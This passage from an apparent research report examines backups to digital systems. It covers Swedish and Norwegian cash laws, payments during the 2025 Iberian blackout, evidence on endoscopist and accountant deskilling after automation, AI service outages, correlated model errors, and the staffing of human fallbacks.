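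The Council on Legislation, which reviews Swedish bills, called the law unnecessary and ineffective. About 97% of food shops already accepted cash, and the inquiry found no pharmacy that refused it. No authority supervises the duty to accept cash, there are no penalties, and customers gain no enforceable right. The government replied that it would cost shops more to bring cash back later than to keep accepting it now. That is a good reason to act early, but it leaves open what would happen if a supermarket chain stopped taking cash in 2030.

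The law may be extended. Parliament has asked the government to investigate including some public services, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*. The Riksbank also wants to include staffed petrol stations, because fuel matters in a crisis and all the major chains with staffed stations already take cash.

Norway gives consumers a stronger right to pay in cash. Since 1 October 2024, any business that regularly sells to consumers from its own premises must let them pay in cash if they can pay there in other ways, under a section of the Financial Contracts Act quoted by Cash Matters, a pro-cash campaign. Fiscal Solutions' *New cash payment rules in Norway* says the right applies up to 20,000 kroner and businesses that ignore it can be fined. Life in Norway's *Norway Strengthens Right to Pay in Cash* reports that the government wanted people who are uncomfortable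 with digital services to be able to pay like everyone else.

Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, explains in *The right to pay cash* that Norwegian law had already entitled consumers to pay in cash. Some shops still put up card-only signs. Shops may well ignore the Swedish law too, since it has no penalties.

### What worked in the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. It came back in some areas by late afternoon and in others only the next morning, and phone and internet connections often took longer to recover. *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain's Payment Systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025), a study for Spain's central bank, compared card payments that day with those on a similar Monday three weeks earlier. The table covers noon to midnight.

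| Type of business | 7 April (€m) | 28 April (€m) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large distribution and food firms | 225 | 147 | −35% |
| Petrol stations | 43 | 23 | −46% |
| Restaurants | 69 | 26 | −62% |
| Supermarkets | 46 | 17 | −63% |
| Other retail | 148 | 45 | −69% |
| All businesses | 757 | 340 | −55% |

Card payments at small shops fell by more than 80% at the worst moments. Many small shops closed because they had no power for computers, scales and invoicing. Flat batteries in card terminals were not the main problem, since a terminal's battery usually lasts about 24 hours in normal use.

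Large shops were more likely than small ones to have generators, and some could accept cards offline. In an offline payment, the terminal approves the purchase without contacting the card's issuer, up to a limit the issuer has set, after checking that the chip is genuine and the PIN is correct. In the early afternoon, the number of card payments at large shops was close to normal.

Cash machines did badly. Fewer than 4% had a backup power source that could keep them running, and even those needed a network connection. Some of the working machines ran out of notes, as González Constán (2026), in *How do we pay when the power goes out?*, recounts. Cash withdrawals fell by 34%, and payments through Bizum, Spain's equivalent of Swish, by 75%. (Carta and Moreno Azofra (2025), in *28A*, report smaller falls in the affected areas, of 25% and 44%, probably because they used data from a single bank.)

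Withdrawals then rose to 114% above normal on the first day after the blackout and 105% on the second. Over the three days, people withdrew more cash than usual, by nearly two ordinary days' worth. In *Keep calm and carry cash*, an article for the European Central Bank, Faella and Zamora-Pérez (2025) attribute the rise to people replacing cash they had spent and perhaps building up larger reserves. Withdrawals also rose in places that never lost power, such as the Balearic and Canary Islands.

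Nobody measured how much people spent in cash during the blackout. González Constán, who works in the central bank's cash department, writes that cash helped Spain get through the emergency. That is plausible, since 39% of Spaniards kept a reserve of cash at home. CaixaBank Research estimates that household spending fell by 34% that day, but it tracked cash through withdrawals, so it would have missed purchases made with notes people already had.

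Cash probably helped most in small shops that could stay open and add up the bill on paper. Customers with cash still could not buy petrol from pumps without electricity, and supermarkets with generators could often take cards. Cash would be more useful in a cyberattack that stopped card payments but left the power on than in a blackout, because shops could then trade normally.

People in Spain also use cash far more than people in Sweden do. According to González Constán, 57% of people in Spain used cash every day in 2025, so many customers would have had notes and many shops would have had change. In a Swedish blackout, fewer people could count on having notes or getting change.

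### Fixed costs and other people's benefits

The Riksbank estimates that the average cash payment in Sweden cost society SEK 13.4 in 2021, compared with SEK 4.4 for a card or Swish payment. One reason, as the Riksbank's *Payments cost* explains, is that payment systems have high fixed costs and low costs for each additional payment. When people stop using cash, most of the cost of vans, machines and counting centres remains and is spread over fewer payments.

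A hypothetical region of 200,000 people shows how this can close a network that is still worth having. Its cash network costs SEK 10 million a year to keep open, plus SEK 3 per payment. Each regular user makes 50 cash payments a year. Shops and banks will together cover up to SEK 12 per payment, and they give up cash if it costs more.

Suppose digital payments also have a one-in-ten chance each year of failing for several days, and that being able to use cash during a failure would be worth SEK 200 to each resident. On average, the cash backup would be worth SEK 20 per resident a year, or SEK 4 million for the region.

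| Regular cash users | Cost per payment | Yearly shortfall | Net effect of closing the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000 | SEK 8.00 | none | stays open |
| 22,500 | SEK 11.89 | none | stays open |
| 20,000 | SEK 13.00 | SEK 1 million | region loses SEK 3 million |
| 10,000 | SEK 23.00 | SEK 5.5 million | region gains SEK 1.5 million |

With 20,000 users, shops and banks close the network to avoid a loss of SEK 1 million, and residents lose a backup worth SEK 4 million. Closing the network makes sense for the region as a whole only below about 13,300 users, as in the case with 10,000. That threshold is somewhat lower if the remaining users' preference for cash also counts.

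Each regular user makes 50 cash payments a year, and each payment brings in SEK 9 more than it costs to process, so she contributes SEK 450 a year towards the fixed costs. That money helps keep the backup available to all 200,000 residents, but nobody pays her for it. Her own share of the backup is worth only SEK 20 a year, and she would probably keep even that if she switched to a card, since one person's departure rarely closes a network. She therefore has little reason to keep using cash if it is inconvenient. When the Riksbank asks people to use cash regularly, it is in effect asking them to support the backup voluntarily.

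Faella and Zamora-Pérez describe people's cash holdings as a benefit to society, a "spare tire" for the payment system. But holding cash and using it help in different ways. Notes in a drawer can be spent in an emergency, but they don't help cover the yearly cost of the network, and they are of little use if the local shop has stopped taking cash.

People who decline AI can benefit others in a similar way when they help pay for a shared service. A publisher that hires human translators helps keep them in the trade, and other publishers could turn to them if an AI service failed. A bank customer who insists on speaking to a person helps keep a telephone line staffed. Someone who writes her own letters keeps up a useful skill, but that does not help a stranger who needs a letter written.

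### Four ways to preserve a backup

The most direct remedy is a subsidy. In the example with 20,000 users, SEK 5 a year from each resident would cover the shortfall. Sweden has instead put much of the cost on its largest banks, which since 2021 have had to provide places to withdraw cash and deposit takings. The banks' customers, including those who never use cash, presumably pay for this. That is reasonable if they benefit from the backup. The Swedish Bankers' Association, however, argues that cash services have no viable business model and that the state should take responsibility for the basic infrastructure.

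A duty to accept cash gives people somewhere to spend it, which neither a subsidy nor a well-stocked cash machine can guarantee. But it does not make anyone pay in cash, so the cost per cash payment can keep rising. More shops would then qualify for the Swedish exemption for those that could not afford to stay open if they had to accept cash. Small rural shops would probably qualify first, and their customers may have no alternative nearby.

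The state can also run part of the system itself. According to Riksbank's *Aino Bunge* (2026), the Riksbank has set up new reserve stocks of banknotes and several new cash depots, the fifth and last of which opened in Sundsvall in early 2026. It makes sense for the state to hold reserves for a rare emergency because no company can do so profitably. But only Bankomat and Loomis have agreements to collect notes from the depots, so the supply still depends on two companies.

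Offline digital payment avoids the problem of low use because people use the same cards every day. In October 2025, the Riksbank and the payments industry agreed to extend offline card payments for food, medicine and fuel to cover disruptions of up to seven days, with a target date of 1 July 2026. The Riksbank is also looking into an offline version of Swish, and the planned digital euro would have one too.

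Judging by the Spanish figures, generators and offline cards would be more useful than additional cash machines in a failure lasting a few hours. The case for offline cards is weaker in longer failures. Terminals need recharging, someone has to bear the loss if customers spend money they do not have, and people without a bank card are left out. A serious fault in the cards or terminals could also disable both the main system and the backup.

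### Cost, crime and sudden demand

Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, opposed the duty to accept cash, arguing that people who depend on cash would gain more from digital tools that are easier to use. This is a strong objection to preserving cash for the sake of inclusion, but easier apps would not help anyone during a network failure.

The cost argument against keeping cash is weaker than the Riksbank's figures suggest. A cash payment costs society SEK 9 more than a card payment, but one person switching to cards saves society much less than that per payment, because the fixed costs remain until the cash network closes. The Riksbank also points out that its study left out benefits, including any value cash has as a backup. Someone still has to pay to keep the old system running, and in the example this stops being worthwhile once use falls far enough.

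Cash also helps criminals. Swedish police estimate that people carry billions of kronor in cash out of the country each year, often to launder money or finance more crime. Reported shop robberies have nearly halved, but businesses that handle cash still face a higher risk than those that do not. Supporters of the law reply that its ceiling of about SEK 5,900 covers groceries without obliging shops to take large sums, and that shops may refuse repeated purchases that look like money laundering. The Riksbank would go further and ban cash purchases above SEK 10,000 in shops. These limits would do little to stop robbers, who can still steal an ordinary day's takings.

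The hardest question is whether a little-used cash system could cope with a sudden rush. People in highly digital countries still turn to cash in a crisis. In the month after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, central banks in Finland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states issued 36% more cash than Faella and Zamora-Pérez would have expected without the invasion. In Spain, banks and security firms restocked cash machines quickly after the blackout, but they could use 16 central bank branches and 42 other distribution centres.

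Sweden's cash system faltered in 2025 without any crisis. Bankomat took over its cash transport from Loomis, and between May and September up to 30% of its machines were out of service at times. The banks still met their legal target, which requires 99.7% of the population to live within 25 kilometres of a place to withdraw cash. One reason is that ICA supermarkets count towards the target, although only customers of two banks can withdraw money there, and only when the till has enough cash. The supervising agency calculated that banks could close 838 machines in the three largest cities and still comply.

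The distance to the nearest cash machine is a poor measure of how many people the machines can serve. Sweden has about 2,000 places with cash machines and roughly eight million adults, or 4,000 adults for each place. At one customer a minute, a single machine running nonstop would need nearly three days to serve 4,000 people, even if it never ran out of notes. Some places have several machines and not everyone would come, but the queues would still be long.

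The Riksbank wants stricter rules, under which a withdrawal point would count only if it had enough cash and served more than one bank's customers. Its advice to keep SEK 1,000 at home would also help, because people who already have cash don't need to queue to withdraw it. If every adult followed this advice, households would hold about SEK 8 billion before a crisis began. Shops would still need change and a way to work out the bill, which is easier for staff who handle cash every day.

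## Polish endoscopists working without AI after using it

Preserving an older method requires money, equipment and people who can still use it. If working with AI makes people worse at working without it, an organisation that adopts AI becomes less able to return to the older method, even if it keeps all its staff. The most discussed evidence comes from four Polish clinics, where experienced doctors began using AI in some colonoscopies and then found fewer growths in those they did without it. Later studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline. The clearest case of lost skill comes from an accounting firm that left a whole task to software for seven years.

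### The fall from 28% to 22%

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

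*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. The study excludes each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

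| Colonoscopies without AI | Before (795) | After (648) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients with cancer found | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The first row shows the adenoma detection rate, the study's main measure. It fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), with declines at all four centres. None of the other changes was statistically significant.

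At the lower rate, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients out of every 1,000. Patients of doctors with high detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it, probably because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor looks. But many adenomas are tiny and would never become dangerous. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of screening technology, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. The fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate therefore can't be converted directly into a number of extra cancers.

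*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that the steady detection rate for advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks because advanced adenomas were so rare in the sample that the study could have missed a rise or fall of nearly half, and a less attentive doctor would probably miss small growths first.

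### Other explanations for the fall

Patients in the second period were more often men than those in the first, which should have raised the detection rate, but also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The adjustment could not correct for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

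A more serious problem is that the centres' workload rose between the two periods. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took.

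The results with AI also suggest that something besides its absence was at work. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. If they had simply come to depend on the tool, one would expect them to do at least as well as before when it was on. A heavier workload or different patients could have lowered both figures. (The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% is small enough to be chance.)

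Three months is also a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill. To rule out other trends over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in that period. The same argument makes it unlikely that AI had eroded their skills. The researchers propose that relying on AI leaves doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work alone. That would still harm patients, but a doctor could presumably recover concentration faster than ability.

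The study prompted several letters. In one, published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that because AI spots growths reliably, doctors may practise this skill less and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. They called this "skill reallocation" and considered it harmful only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect was real.

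### Later results from Norway and Japan

Mori also took part in a Norwegian trial that found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

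| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the trial narrowly rules out a fall as large as the Polish one but not a smaller one. AI also didn't improve these doctors' rate while it was on, so they had little reason to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors benefited from AI, but their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

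Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after AI was no longer available, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any deskilling may fade once people stop using AI. That is possible, but a Japanese hospital with an arrangement closer to the Polish one also saw no decline. The hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies there over three years. In the rooms without AI, detection rates improved among doctors who had started with high rates and stayed about the same among the others.

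The study took place at a single hospital, and the research team included developers of the AI system, as the otherwise enthusiastic editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* acknowledges. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, and suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small polyps, so the difference may instead be due to sicker patients in those rooms, despite the researchers' efforts to match the two groups.

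Together, the three studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of detection skill is unlikely, at least over the few years they cover. In all three, doctors using AI still guided the camera and examined the bowel themselves, so they kept practising much of the skill.

### The accounting firm that forgot a step

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes accountants who had almost entirely stopped practising a skill after their firm automated it. The northern European firm, which had nearly 1,000 employees, adopted software in 2008 to calculate depreciation, the yearly loss in value of clients' buildings, machines and other assets. This is complicated because company accounts and tax returns follow different rules, and accountants have to track the differences from year to year.

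In 2015 managers withdrew the software to simplify the firm's computer systems. The replacement could not do these calculations, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two kinds of depreciation. The old software had always done this, and one accountant said they had not even known it needed doing. The firm had to call in the software supplier's consultants to trace and correct the errors.

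Nobody noticed the loss earlier because the software worked so well. Penttinen told Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating…*, that the system had been in a way "too perfect". Its reports were correct whether or not the person submitting them understood them, and the tax agency's once routine questions almost stopped. When one did arrive, accountants could paste in the software's suggested answer. The software could also show explanations of its calculations, but the staff rarely read them. Managers saw only that work was getting done faster. They sent one designated expert to outside training, encouraged the others to go, and never tested anyone's skills. The expert left soon after managers decided to drop the software.

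The case rests on interviews, and only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss first-hand. Two of the accountants had joined around the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points, so part of the apparent deskilling was a failure to acquire the skill. The new system would also have slowed anyone down, but that does not explain why experienced accountants left out a necessary step. The firm made training compulsory, and staff studied old files to work out what the software had done. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, their skills were clearly improving.

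### Experiments on learning with AI

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from differences between people because researchers randomly assign who gets to use it. Most of these experiments test students or people learning something new, and their results conflict.

The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes two experiments in which AI harmed learning, one with high-school students and one with software developers. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar effect in adults solving arithmetic and reading problems. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports no measurable benefit or harm to students in a university course on mathematical proofs, while *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a clear benefit.

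| Participants | With AI | Later, without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly 1,000 high-school students, maths | Practice grades 48% higher | Exam results 17% lower |
| 52 developers, new programming library | Not given | Quiz scores of about 50%, against 67% for those who never had AI |
| 1,222 adults, arithmetic and reading | Better | Worse, and more likely to give up |
| 153 students, proof course | Homework 2.6 points higher | Exam scores of 70 and 72, no significant difference |
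| Students, one learning session | Learned with AI's help | Test scores about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, with gains still present a week later |

The adults had used AI for only 10 to 15 minutes. People don't forget arithmetic that quickly, so these participants had more likely lost patience than ability. *When AI performs, what remains?* makes the same point about tests given immediately after researchers take AI away. Tests given after a longer gap are more informative. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites an experiment in which 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one.

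How people use AI seems to explain much of the disagreement. In the experiment that found a benefit, the gains were mainly among participants who asked for explanations, while those who had AI write for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. Among the 1,222 adults, the harm was mainly to those who asked for solutions instead of hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where later performance depended more on how much people had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

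But participants in these comparisons chose how to use AI, and keener students may be more likely to ask for explanations. The high-school experiment provides better evidence because some students received a version of the tutor designed to guide them, and it did less harm than the unrestricted version. This also fits the accounting case, where the software supplied finished answers and the staff did not have to work anything out.

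### Why people who never used AI matter

None of the three colonoscopy studies had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Suppose the detection rate at similar Polish clinics without AI had also fallen over the same months, from 28% to 25%. A shared factor, such as the season or the suspended screening programme, would then explain three points of the six-point fall, leaving three to attribute to AI. If the rate at those clinics had stayed at 28%, AI would be the most likely cause of the whole fall.

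A study with a comparison group would need about twice as many colonoscopies in each group and period to keep the same margin of error, because comparing two changes is less precise than measuring one. With a comparison group the size of the original study, even a real six-point effect could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

Doctors who have never used AI would also provide a cleaner baseline for estimating how much it helps. After AI was introduced in Poland, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used it and 22.4% when they didn't, an apparent benefit of about three percentage points. But the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI, and compared with that rate, there was no benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that other trials exaggerate the value of AI in this way, because the doctors who provide the "without AI" results also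 use it on other days.

People who refuse AI are an imperfect comparison group. Some scientists avoid it to protect their programming skills, and they may work harder at those skills than their colleagues do. Comparing them with users would then make AI look more damaging than it is. A clinic that cannot afford AI may also have older cameras or less training, which would make AI look less damaging than it is.

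*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes introducing AI to teams in a random order. Teams still waiting for the tool would serve as the comparison group and would differ from the others only by chance. But every team eventually gets the tool, so the comparison with non-users ends when the last team starts using it.

The same thing happens more gradually as AI spreads through society. People who have never used AI are already scarce in the paid online samples that many researchers rely on, and those who remain are likely to become less typical, as Americans without the internet did. Randomised experiments only partly solve the problem. Their control groups go without AI during the experiment, but many participants presumably use it at home, so the experiments measure the effect of a session or a course, not of years of use.

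Once everyone uses AI, researchers can still compare heavy users with light ones, or take the tool away for a while, as in Norway. They can also consult old records, although patients and equipment change over time. Doctors who trained with AI from the start will have no earlier record of how well they worked without it.

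## When AI services fail

People who still work without AI may be useful during AI outages as well as in research. The major outages of 2025 and 2026 lasted hours, not days, so most of the interrupted work could wait. In a longer outage, the skills that AI users had kept would usually matter more than the few colleagues who had never used AI. Non-users would matter most in jobs that users could no longer do at all without AI, and in catching errors shared by everyone using the same model.

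### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Companies that run AI services publish incident reports after serious failures. Three of the largest affected ChatGPT.

| Date | Duration | Cause | What users could not do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9–10 June 2025 | 15 hours | Routine server update | Count on an answer, since up to 35% of requests failed |
| 18 November 2025 | 3 hours | Fault at Cloudflare, a network company | Open ChatGPT in a web browser |
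| 21 November 2026 | 3.5 hours | Database maintenance | Log in, chat or upload files reliably, since up to 75% of requests failed |

OpenAI traced the June 2025 outage to an update that cut many of its servers off from the network. The worst six hours began at 10 a.m. London time and fell mainly in the European working day. The repair took longer because OpenAI had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers quickly. OpenAI then planned regular recovery drills.

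The November 2025 outage began at a supplier, Cloudflare, when a change to a database doubled the size of a file its network used to detect bots, and the software reading the file crashed (Cloudflare, 2025). OpenAI (2025) reported that its phone apps kept working. But Claude, a rival chatbot made by Anthropic, also had trouble, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Anyone who had planned to switch to Claude if ChatGPT failed might have found that both depended on Cloudflare.

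*OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that maintenance on a login database knocked out both of its replicas at once, so the backup failed along with the system it supported. The outage happened on a Saturday, when businesses use AI much less, and the same fault on a Tuesday would have interrupted more work.

Smaller failures have been frequent, and they often stopped only some users. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026) describes three hours on 11 March when people could not sign in to its programming tool, although other companies' software could still reach Claude directly. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar failure in April, when programmers who had already signed in could keep working. OpenAI (2026) reported that a fault in June made its programming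 tool, Codex, reject requests as if users had exceeded their limits. Repeated requests can also prolong a failure, as OpenAI (2026) found when they slowed recovery in one region after a faulty configuration change in February.

When the reports give a cause, it is usually the company's own maintenance or configuration changes, and never an attack. Fifteen hours is less than 0.2% of a year. A copywriter who loses ChatGPT for an afternoon can answer her email and finish the draft the next day. Work that cannot wait, such as dispatching ambulances, needs a fallback within minutes, which only people already on shift can provide.

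These reports count failed requests rather than lost work, and they do not record whether non-users took over any of that work. The value of non-users in a longer failure therefore has to be estimated.

### A hundred clerks without AI

Suppose an office has 100 clerks. Ninety use AI and handle three cases a day each, while the other ten work without it and handle one each, for a total of 280 cases a day. If the AI fails for several days, the non-users still handle ten cases a day. The users are out of practice and manage 0.7 each, or 63 in total, so the office handles 73 cases a day, 26% of normal. If the users had kept their full skill, the office would handle 100 cases a day, or 36% of normal.

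The office would lose 180 of the 207 missing cases even if nobody had lost any skill, because the users no longer have a tool that tripled their output. Lost skill accounts for the other 27. The ten non-users make little difference. If they had used AI too, the office would handle 70 cases during the failure instead of 73.

Non-use adds those three cases on a day when AI is down, but on every normal day the ten non-users handle 20 fewer cases than they would with AI. If AI is down one day in 100, each extra case handled that day would have to be worth about 660 ordinary ones to justify non-use as insurance. That is conceivable for emergency calls but not for parking permits.

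The answer changes if users have lost more of their skill, or if there are more non-users.

| Cases an AI user can handle unaided | Output with 10 non-users | Non-users' share | Output with 30 non-users | Non-users' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 100 | 10% | 100 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 73 | 14% | 79 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 37 | 27% | 51 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 19 | 53% | 37 | 81% |
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 30 | 100% |

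Ten non-users do more than half of the work the office can still handle only once the users have lost about nine tenths of their skill. The evidence on doctors suggests a much smaller loss. Detection rates among the Polish endoscopists fell by about a fifth, and later studies found no decline. The accounting firm that forgot a step in its depreciation work was much closer to the bottom of the table. In such a firm, a few people who had kept doing the calculations by hand would have been very valuable, probably more as teachers than as extra workers. If users can handle only 0.1 cases each, the office handles 19 cases. If the ten non-users stop doing their own cases and coach the others up to 0.4 each, it handles 36.

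A threefold gain from AI may be too high an estimate for many jobs. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. With a 15% gain, the office would normally handle 113.5 cases and could still handle 73 during a failure, or 64% of normal. Newer tools probably help more than that one. As tools improve, output falls further when they stop working, even if nobody's skill declines.

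Employers can also use AI to cut staff. If the office needs to handle only 100 cases a day, 30 users and 10 non-users are enough. During a failure, those 40 clerks would handle 31 cases, with the non-users accounting for about a third of them. Even if the users had kept their full skill, the office could handle only 40 cases, because the other 60 clerks would be gone.

### What non-users need in order to help

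The ten clerks in the example already have the right jobs and know the current rules, but most real non-users do not. About a third of American adults who never use a chatbot are 65 or older, and more than half have no paid job. A retired claims handler may remember the principles of the work but not this year's forms, and a roofer who has never used ChatGPT cannot take over from an insurance clerk. A programmer who writes all her code without AI could take over urgent repairs from colleagues on her team, but she would have much more trouble with an unfamiliar program at another company.

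Non-users also need tools that still work. The Cloudflare failure reportedly affected Shopify, which runs online shops, and the website of New Jersey's public transport system. Someone who has never used a chatbot could have lost access to her online shop or her timetable that day. An office can process cases by hand only if staff can open its records. If they can reach those records only through an AI assistant, clerks who decline to use it may be as unable to work during an outage as everyone else.

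An AI failure at a supplier can cause the same problem later. A clerk who writes every decision herself may still receive documents sorted by another company's AI. If that AI failed, her work would stop once the sorted documents ran out. She is like the Amish building crews who own no cars but need drivers.

Many firms may not know where they depend on AI. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), which proposes applying to AI the British rules for keeping financial services running, points out that AI often arrives inside a purchased product. The firm's list of what each service depends on may omit that AI. Until somebody checks, a manager cannot tell whether a team that avoids chatbots works without AI.

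### When many users share one error

AI can also fail while appearing to work. Shelby gives the example of a model that scores credit applications and gradually becomes less accurate after the lender starts serving a new kind of customer. It still answers every request on time, so the systems that monitor outages detect no problem. Similarly, Cloudflare customers on an older version of its software saw no error messages, but the bot detector gave every visitor a score of zero, and websites that blocked bots turned away real people.

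Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop. The main danger is that they all make the same mistake about the same person. If three lenders use one model that wrongly rejects 5% of sound applicants, one sound applicant in 20 can't get a loan from any of them. Now suppose one of the lenders decides by hand instead and wrongly rejects 10%. The average error rate rises from 5% to 6.7%, but if that lender's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, all three lenders reject only one sound applicant in 200.

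In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that sharing an algorithm can be harmful even when it is more accurate than the alternatives and never breaks down. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each does better by using the more accurate algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, the firm that picks second takes the next name on the same list and adds no judgment of its own. Together, the two firms can end up with worse employees than if each had used its own, less accurate method.

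Switching to another company's model removes only part of the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

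People who work without AI are a more independent check, but an imperfect one. Human lenders share prejudices, and a clerk who avoids chatbots may still look up a rule on a web page that a chatbot wrote. Diversity among lenders also helps a rejected applicant only if she can reach one that decides without AI.

Detecting errors takes far fewer non-users than replacing a failed service. If a model gets 5% of cases wrong, a random sample of 50 cases has a 92% chance of containing at least one mistake. The ten clerks could work through such a sample in a week. They would have to decide the cases before seeing the model's answers, and somebody would have to investigate the disagreements, because the clerk will sometimes be wrong.

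### Staffing and rehearsing a fallback

Many companies name human staff as their backup for AI. Shelby argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". The staff must exist, know how to do the work without AI and practise often enough to stay capable. Suppose a bank's customers mostly talk to an AI assistant, with a call centre in reserve. As long as the assistant works well, managers have a reason to cut the call centre, and each cut leaves it less able to take over if the assistant fails. Shelby recommends that firms test a fallback by using it, and treat a failed test as a serious finding.

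The rule is hard to dispute, and a firm can apply it cheaply by switching the assistant off for a morning. However, Shelby's examples are simplified, and the rule does not specify how large a fallback should be. A call centre big enough to handle every call would cancel much of the saving from AI. Sweden has the same difficulty paying for a cash network that few people use. Most banks would do better to keep enough trained staff for urgent calls, such as reports of fraud, and let the rest queue.

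A firm also has to prepare before it knows anything is wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that training begun in response to a problem cannot protect decisions made before the training takes effect. If a new clerk needs six months to learn the work, an office that starts training on the day the AI fails will be short of clerks for six months. The accounting firm needed about two years to rebuild its skills.

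Liu and colleagues recommend rehearsing for outages of the AI tool and giving less experienced workers occasional tasks without it, to see whether they are learning or only appear to be. They also warn against sending every difficult case to the same specialist. The accounting firm, for example, lost its one designated expert.

### Practice without AI

The clerks' office could also maintain its fallback by having all 100 clerks use AI but work without it one day in ten, instead of having ten clerks who never use it. Normal output would average about 280 cases a day either way, because clerks would spend a tenth of their time working by hand. But if regular practice keeps everyone's unaided output at 0.9 cases a day, the office handles 90 cases a day in a failure instead of 73. Shared practice is better in a failure as long as it keeps average unaided output above 0.73 cases a day per clerk.

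Nobody has measured whether one day in ten is enough. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to answer this kind of question with a simulation. Its main equation is:

change in skill = α × (H + ε) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D

H is a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of their work they hand to AI. The first part of the equation is learning, which happens only through the work they still do themselves (1 − D). The second part is forgetting, which grows with the share they hand over. α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε is a small number that lets someone with no skill start learning again. In a second equation, people hand over more work when AI is better at it than they are and when others are doing the same.

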